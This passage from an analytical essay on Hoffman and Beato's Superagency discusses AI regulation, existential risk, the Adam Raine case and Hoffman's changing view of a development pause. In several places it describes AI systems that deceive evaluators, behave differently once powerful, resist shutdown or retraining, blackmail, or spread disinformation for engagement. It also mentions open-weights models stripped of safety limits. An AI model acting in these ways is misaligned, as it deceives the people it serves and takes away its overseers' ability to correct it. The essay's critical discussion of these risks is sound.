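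Hoffman asked European governments to regulate less. At the Council he compared AI to a football match between the Chinese and the Americans in which the European Union wants to be the referee, and said that the referee never wins. Vice President JD Vance made a similar case against regulation in Paris in early 2025, and Hoffman admitted he was somewhat uncomfortable agreeing with part of it. He disliked Vance's contempt for America's allies.

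Hoffman's most detailed proposal at the Council concerned terrorist videos on social media. He would set a measure of the harm, make companies hire auditors to report on it, and charge them more as the numbers rise. One viewing might cost a company very little, but the company would face a charge once 10,000 people had seen a video and another at 100,000. Each company could decide how to avoid the charges. Hoffman preferred this to a fifteen-minute delay on everything people post, which a legislator might be tempted to order.

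This would be real regulation, with potentially severe penalties. It suits harms that are easy to count and that a society can survive while they accumulate. It would be much harder to apply to lost jobs or concentrated power, because nobody agrees on what to count or which company should pay.

A lot would also depend on who chose the measures. Hoffman told the Council that people from the industry must help guide regulation because "nobody else actually really understands it", and that academics generally do not understand the scale of these systems. Regulators do need technical knowledge held mostly inside the companies. But if the companies also help decide what counts as harm, the conflict of interest that Corbyn asked Hoffman about will affect the law too.

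## Loss of control and existential risk, 2025 to 2026

Iterative deployment works only if someone notices a released system's faults and can still fix them. Cars met both conditions because crashes were easy to see, and even after a bad one, carmakers, legislators and nearly every other driver could still learn from it. Critics who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, think AI could fail in ways that people would not notice and could not fix.

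### Errors that nobody can undo

Their main concern is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Such a system might behave well during testing but differently once it has more power, so developers would draw the wrong conclusions from early releases. A very capable system might also resist attempts to shut it down or retrain it, and then nobody could release a corrected version.

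Some optimists about technology share this concern. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding of the world gives people ever more power both to improve it and to damage it. If so, the good record of the printing press and the car is a weaker guide to later inventions, which could do more damage.

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board with Hoffman, comes closer to the book's outlook. Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, does not discuss *Superagency*, but she too favours open-ended experiment and competition over central control. She criticises AI safety advocates for hoping that only one project would lead the field, and for proposing in 2023 that governments license the training of the most powerful models. Yet she thinks catastrophic misuse or misalignment "could indeed be game over" for experiment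 and competition, because dead or powerless people can do neither. She wants people to be able to criticise bad remedies without forgetting the problem. Even if Hoffman and Beato are right to oppose bans, the size of the danger remains an open question.

No AI safety researcher appears to have published a review of *Superagency*, so general arguments like Toner's are the closest thing to a response from that field.

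Slow adoption of AI also supports Hoffman's side in general, because it gives people time to catch faults. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that organisations making high-stakes predictions, such as who will reoffend, mostly still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A major reason is safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. But slow adoption protects people less from chatbots, which anyone can start using at once. The safety in high-stakes prediction also comes from caution before use, which is not what Hoffman and Beato recommend.

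### What the book and the launch interviews offer

In *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the book's introduction as published by the Next Big Idea Club, Hoffman and Beato acknowledge that some AI developers see future superintelligent systems as an extinction-level threat, while others expect malicious people to cause catastrophic damage with AI well before machines could do so on their own. They suggest that HAL, the Borg and the Terminator have shaped people's worst visions of the future, and point out that pessimists and optimists alike are bad at prediction. That is as much a reason to distrust confident forecasts of safety as confident forecasts of doom.

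Hoffman and Beato argue that the surest way to prevent a bad future is to steer towards a better one that makes the bad one harder to reach. This makes sense for misuse, since better defences make attacks harder. But for misalignment, people would need trustworthy systems to protect them from untrustworthy ones, and would first have to tell the two apart.

In an otherwise friendly review that Asia Times republished in April 2025, Urban Lehner, a former Asia correspondent of the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Hoffman and Beato "fail to answer" how serious the risk of a Terminator scenario is. He doubted that innovation alone could contain that risk. He suspected that Hoffman had a convincing answer and wished Hoffman had shared it.

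Lehner's review also retells one of the book's examples of innovation making a product safer. Early motorists broke wrists, arms and jaws while cranking their engines by hand, until Charles Kettering invented the electric starter in 1911. Cadillac offered it the next year and gained a reputation for luxury. Competition worked here because drivers knew about the danger and would pay to avoid it. But customers could not easily tell an AI system with hidden aims from a sound one, so a company would have less to gain from fixing the problem.

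Hoffman said a little more in interviews. In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, Liedtke (2025) asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer who now regards AI as a threat to humanity. Hoffman replied that he compares risks with that of driving to the airport, and does not worry much about one of about that size. This is sensible for one person's own risks but not for a risk to everyone, because after a car crash other people are still alive to make the roads safer. Hoffman accepted the difference and said an existential risk would be a reason to put more energy into protection and steering, but he did not say what that would involve.

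Hoffman made a better argument to Marketplace. He called killer robots a "very remote possibility" and said that caution about them could increase another existential risk, because only AI could work fast enough to stop a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Delay does have dangers, but how much they count against a slowdown depends on whether vaccine research needs the most powerful general models or could manage with existing and specialised ones. More capable AI might also help someone create a pandemic, a kind of misuse he takes seriously.

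At the Council on Foreign Relations, the presider asked Hoffman to argue the doomers' case as if he were in a school debate. He presented it fairly, saying machines that think much faster than people would become much smarter, and then either hostile people would direct them or humans would be in the machines' way. He added that humans have already reordered the world for themselves. His only reply to this case was that it is "not at all clear" anyone will build a superintelligence. In a March 2025 PBS interview, *Reid Hoffman on What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future*, he said early regulation should also prevent "some critical large error". He did not explain what he meant, and neither misalignment nor extinction came up.

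Hoffman's calm also depended on how much time he thought there was. Early in 2025 he said superintelligence was at least decades away, although he told Liedtke that people already had "some version" of it. The two statements are compatible if the second referred to systems that beat people at particular tasks. By September 2026 he was writing that decisions made in the next 36 months would be crucial, and that December, when an interviewer asked about 2029, he predicted only that it would be "chaotic". These later statements suggest much less time for learning by trial and error than "decades" did, though neither gives a new date for superintelligence.

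### The death of Adam Raine

The People Matters reviewer argues that the stakes with AI "may simply be too high for trial-and-error learning". The reviewer cites Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT and whose case is among the legal challenges to OpenAI. Hoffman and Beato treat the failure of earlier attempts to pause AI as support for their approach, but the reviewer suggests it might show a collective failure to take the technology seriously.

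Raine's death shows that users can be harmed when developers look for a product's faults by releasing it, but it is not evidence that AI will escape human control. Society can still correct the product afterwards, as the book's method requires, but only if somebody collects the evidence. Hoffman discussed that problem with one of the industry's best-known critics.

### The conversation with Aza Raskin

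Aza Raskin invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading a web page as the reader moves down it, and works with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for less harmful technology. He has known Hoffman for nearly two decades. They spoke on Possible, the podcast Hoffman hosts with Aria Finger, and the Center rebroadcast the conversation as a *FEED DROP*. The conversation evidently dates from late 2025, because Hoffman says he was talking about AI as "American intelligence" at the start of the year, as he did at the Council in January 2025, and Finger mentions a pause letter from a few weeks earlier.

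Raskin mainly argued that companies were releasing an inscrutable and uncontrollable technology faster than any before it, "under the maximum incentives to cut corners on safety", because the winner could make trillions of dollars. AI systems had already shown deception, blackmail and attempts to preserve themselves. He said nobody has demonstrated control over AI, although people who talk about beating China imagine a race for a weapon they could control.

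Raskin also cited *Moloch's Bargain*, a Stanford experiment in which AI systems competed for sales, likes and other engagement. By his account, the researchers told the systems to be ethical and not to lie, but the systems increased disinformation by 188% to gain 8% more engagement. The experiment supports his point that competition can lead a system to depart from its instructions, but it does not show that developers could not stop such a system.

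Hoffman put the existential risk from AI "above zero" and said the real question was how large it was and what would reduce it. But he rejected a 60% chance of extinction, which he attributed to Hinton, and said he would believe such a figure only if a massive asteroid were on course for Earth. Hinton's own figures vary. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay arguing the case for extinction risk, quotes him at 10% and at more than 50%.

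Rejecting the 60% estimate still leaves a wide range of possible risks. Even a 1% chance of extinction would be far greater than the risk of dying on one drive to the airport, so by Hoffman's own test it would call for extra protection. He agreed that developers should improve their control of AI, but called complete control a chimera and noted that programmers had never got formal checks of ordinary software to work effectively. He is probably right that certainty is unattainable, but how much control is enough still depends on how bad a failure would be.

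Raskin also answered the book's historical argument, saying the most outdated belief about AI was that people will muddle through because they always have. He gave humanity a C minus for its handling of the Industrial Revolution, which brought child labour and lasting pollution as well as great benefits, and thought the same performance with AI would earn an F. Hoffman agreed that people needed a much better grade and thought AI could help them get it.

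Hoffman said he wouldn't be surprised if good research found that chatbots had prevented more suicides than they had caused, since they are available to a depressed person at 11 at night. He compared them to vaccines, which may harm five people in a million while saving 5,000. Raskin replied that only the companies could know the numbers and that they had reason not to look, because the findings could make them liable. He disclosed that he and colleagues had been expert witnesses in cases against the chatbot companies OpenAI and Character.AI.

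Hoffman may be right about the balance of lives saved and lost. But vaccines are an awkward comparison for a defender of permissionless innovation, since regulators normally require trials before the public can get them.

Raskin blamed Raine's death on a business model that rewards engagement. He said ChatGPT had told Raine that it was the only one who understood him. Hoffman replied that OpenAI did not yet have such a business model, but accepted Raskin's point that more users raise the company's value.

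Hoffman and Raskin agreed on some measures despite their different views of the danger. Hoffman said they "1000% agree" on transparency. He again proposed audits, this time of large technology companies' answers to a set list of questions. Raskin also wanted outside researchers involved, because a company can make a problem look small by choosing how to frame the statistics. Both wanted stronger protection for children. Raskin would strictly limit AI companions that profit from children's engagement, and Hoffman suggested sending parents reports on their children's use. Hoffman also thought companies could identify about 98% of users under 18 fairly easily.

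These measures would help with harms like the one in Raine's case, which leave evidence auditors can find. They would help with misalignment only if auditors had tests that a deceptive system could not pass.

### Would a binding pause work?

Raskin wanted companies and countries to coordinate on a different way of developing AI, and would not give a simple answer for or against a pause. Hoffman called pause letters "frankly dumb". He argued that only people who care about safety would slow down, and development would shift to those who don't. The book makes the same argument against heavy restriction.

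That is a good argument against a voluntary pause, but it does not apply to a law that binds every company in a country, or to a treaty under which each country slows down only while it can verify that the others are too. In the best-known pause letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for something close to this: a verifiable pause by all key developers, and a government moratorium if they did not pause quickly.

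A national law would leave foreign competitors free to continue. A treaty would face a problem the book raises, which is that the reward for cheating grows with a technology's power. Hoffman and Beato compare global coordination to herding cats that are armed and have different gods. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly agreed on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that anyone who built a superintelligence and kept control of it would be enormously powerful, but he questioned whether the idea of controlling one makes sense. If governments came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would have much less reason to cheat.

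Verification would be easier if the most powerful models needed huge numbers of specialised chips, because inspectors could count chips and visit data centres. Some of Hoffman's remarks suggest they do. He told Raskin that computing power was becoming more important than data. He also told the Council that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a surprisingly cheap model, almost certainly had some access to larger models. If so, slowing development of the largest models would also slow some of their imitators.

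But Hoffman also said that American export controls on chips slow China down without stopping it, and more efficient methods could let a developer do more with fewer chips. A verified agreement would be hard to reach and police. This practical objection differs from his complaint that pause letters slow only conscientious developers.

### Hoffman's position in late 2026

In his 16 September essay *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) wrote that there is "genuine existential risk" from AI and that it is "genuinely complicated". He noted that researchers had resigned in protest from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said AI developers cannot tell people that their jobs and perhaps their lives are at stake and then ask them to welcome the technology on faith.

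Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower advances in the most powerful models, independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinated government safety requirements. Hoffman called this a serious attempt to reconcile safety with technological leadership. He also welcomed the fact that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that developers need to pace themselves and let evaluators in. But he complained that these ideas do not settle how the benefits of AI will reach ordinary Americans. He thought that if companies and governments can negotiate over safety, they can also negotiate over how to share those benefits.

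He still rejected a moratorium. He said it would depend on unrealistic global cooperation, and that if well-intentioned developers stopped, power would shift to "less accountable hands", including hostile countries such as China. He had made the same argument to Raskin about pause letters.

Hoffman's policy position had changed more than his stated view of the danger. At the Council in January 2025, he favoured audits but said he wouldn't slow development while society worked out how to handle harmful uses. In September 2026, he applauded a plan to slow the most powerful models and criticised extreme accelerationists for treating speed as safety. The book had left room for this change. Its introduction says iterative deployment makes it easier "to change pace" when new evidence justifies it. It is harder to tell whether he now thinks extinction is more likely, because he gave no figure, and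 "very remote", "above zero" and "genuine" could all describe the same small probability.

By December Hoffman sounded less willing to slow down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*, reports that he "still doesn't want anyone to slow down". At a Fortune conference on 7 December, Hoffman said that slowing down does not help people predict the future. Even if he is right, there are other reasons to slow down. Under Amodei's plan, for instance, a slower pace could give evaluators time to examine existing models. Hoffman did not withdraw his praise for that plan, and he did not explain at the conference how it fits with his opposition to slowing down.

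Hoffman expects the "cyber hurricane", a wave of AI-assisted attacks, in 2027 and thinks it has already started. He again used the phrase "above 0%", this time for the chance that people will need to rewrite the internet rather than the chance of extinction. The interviewer had asked whether AI's mathematical ability would force a change in the encryption that protects online communication. Hoffman said engineers would need to regularly upgrade their algorithms as well as their keys, and that encryption built into chips would take longest to fix.

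Hoffman's remedy was to put more computing power into defence. His general approach suits cybersecurity fairly well, because defenders can often find a flaw and repair it. But some releases are hard to reverse even in cybersecurity, since a developer cannot recall an open-weights model once people have copied it. Hoffman pointed to attacks in October that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France. France blamed a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. Hoffman said he had no inside information but thought the attackers had probably used open-weights models stripped of their safety limits.
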